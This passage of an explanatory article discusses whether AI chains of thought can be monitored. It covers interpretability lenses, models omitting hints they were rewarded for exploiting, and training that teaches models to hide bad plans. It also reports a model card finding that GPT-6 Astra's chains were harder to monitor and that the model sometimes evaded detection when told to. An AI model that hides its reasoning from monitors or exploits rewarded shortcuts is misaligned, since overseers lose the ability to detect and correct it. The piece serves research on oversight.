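To test whether such activity affects what the model writes, the researchers asked it to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer. When they replaced the pattern for soccer with the one for rugby, the model answered "Rugby". They also split the model's internal patterns for many concepts into a part the lens can read and a part it can't. The readable part accounted for only about 6% to 7% of a typical pattern's variance. But swapping that part put the new word among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when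 they swapped the rest.

Anthropic reports that when researchers blocked these readable patterns, Claude still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts but lost its more complex reasoning. This suggests that the lens detects something important. *J-Space*, an article on the AI platform Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model, so outsiders can at least try the method.

However, a model can use information that the lens does not show. When asked to continue a passage whose next word had to be an adjective, the model correctly supplied "unacceptable", but the word "adjective" never appeared in the lens. It appeared only when the researchers asked what part of speech would come next. The basic method also misses concepts that the model cannot write as a single unit of text. A suspicious word in the lens can therefore alert a reader to something that the chain of thought leaves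 out, but the absence of such words does not prove that the chain is complete.

### Keeping the chain readable

Developers can already read chains of thought in large numbers, while research on a model's internals is still slow and partial. In mid-2025, researchers from several organizations published a position paper in favour of keeping chains readable. Gizmodo reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was among them, and that they called the chain a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI systems. They also warned against relying on chains alone.

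The case requires only monitorability, which means that someone reading the chain can spot the behaviour they are looking for, even if the chain leaves other things out. A model may have to write down its intermediate results when a task is too hard to solve internally, and the algebra problems suggest that this happens. In Young's tests, chains were also most likely to acknowledge the hints about graders and stolen answers, which a monitor would most want to know about. But Chen's models almost never mentioned the hints that training had rewarded them for exploiting.

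Training can also make chains of thought less informative. If a grader penalizes a chain for describing a bad plan, the model may learn to keep the plan but stop describing it. OpenAI says it therefore does not show the chain to automated graders during training. This conflicts with process supervision, because grading the steps may improve the arguments but gives a developer less reason to trust that they reflect the model's real reasoning.

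Leaving the chain of thought ungraded has not been enough to preserve monitorability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) reported that the model's chains were harder to monitor than those of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain and was less likely to include incriminating information. When tests instructed it to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card as saying that monitorability was "significantly lower" at most output lengths, so shorter output cannot fully explain the decline.

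OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. In its other tests, Astra behaved better than Sol, with about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. That is encouraging, but if the monitors relied partly on the chain of thought, some of the drop could be misbehaviour they no longer detected. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models besides reading the chain of thought.

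Astra is a looped transformer, a network that passes its internal activity through the same layers several times, so it can do more computation before writing anything. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra's own chains than about the precedent, because other companies might extend the technique until no readable reasoning was left. One of them, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.
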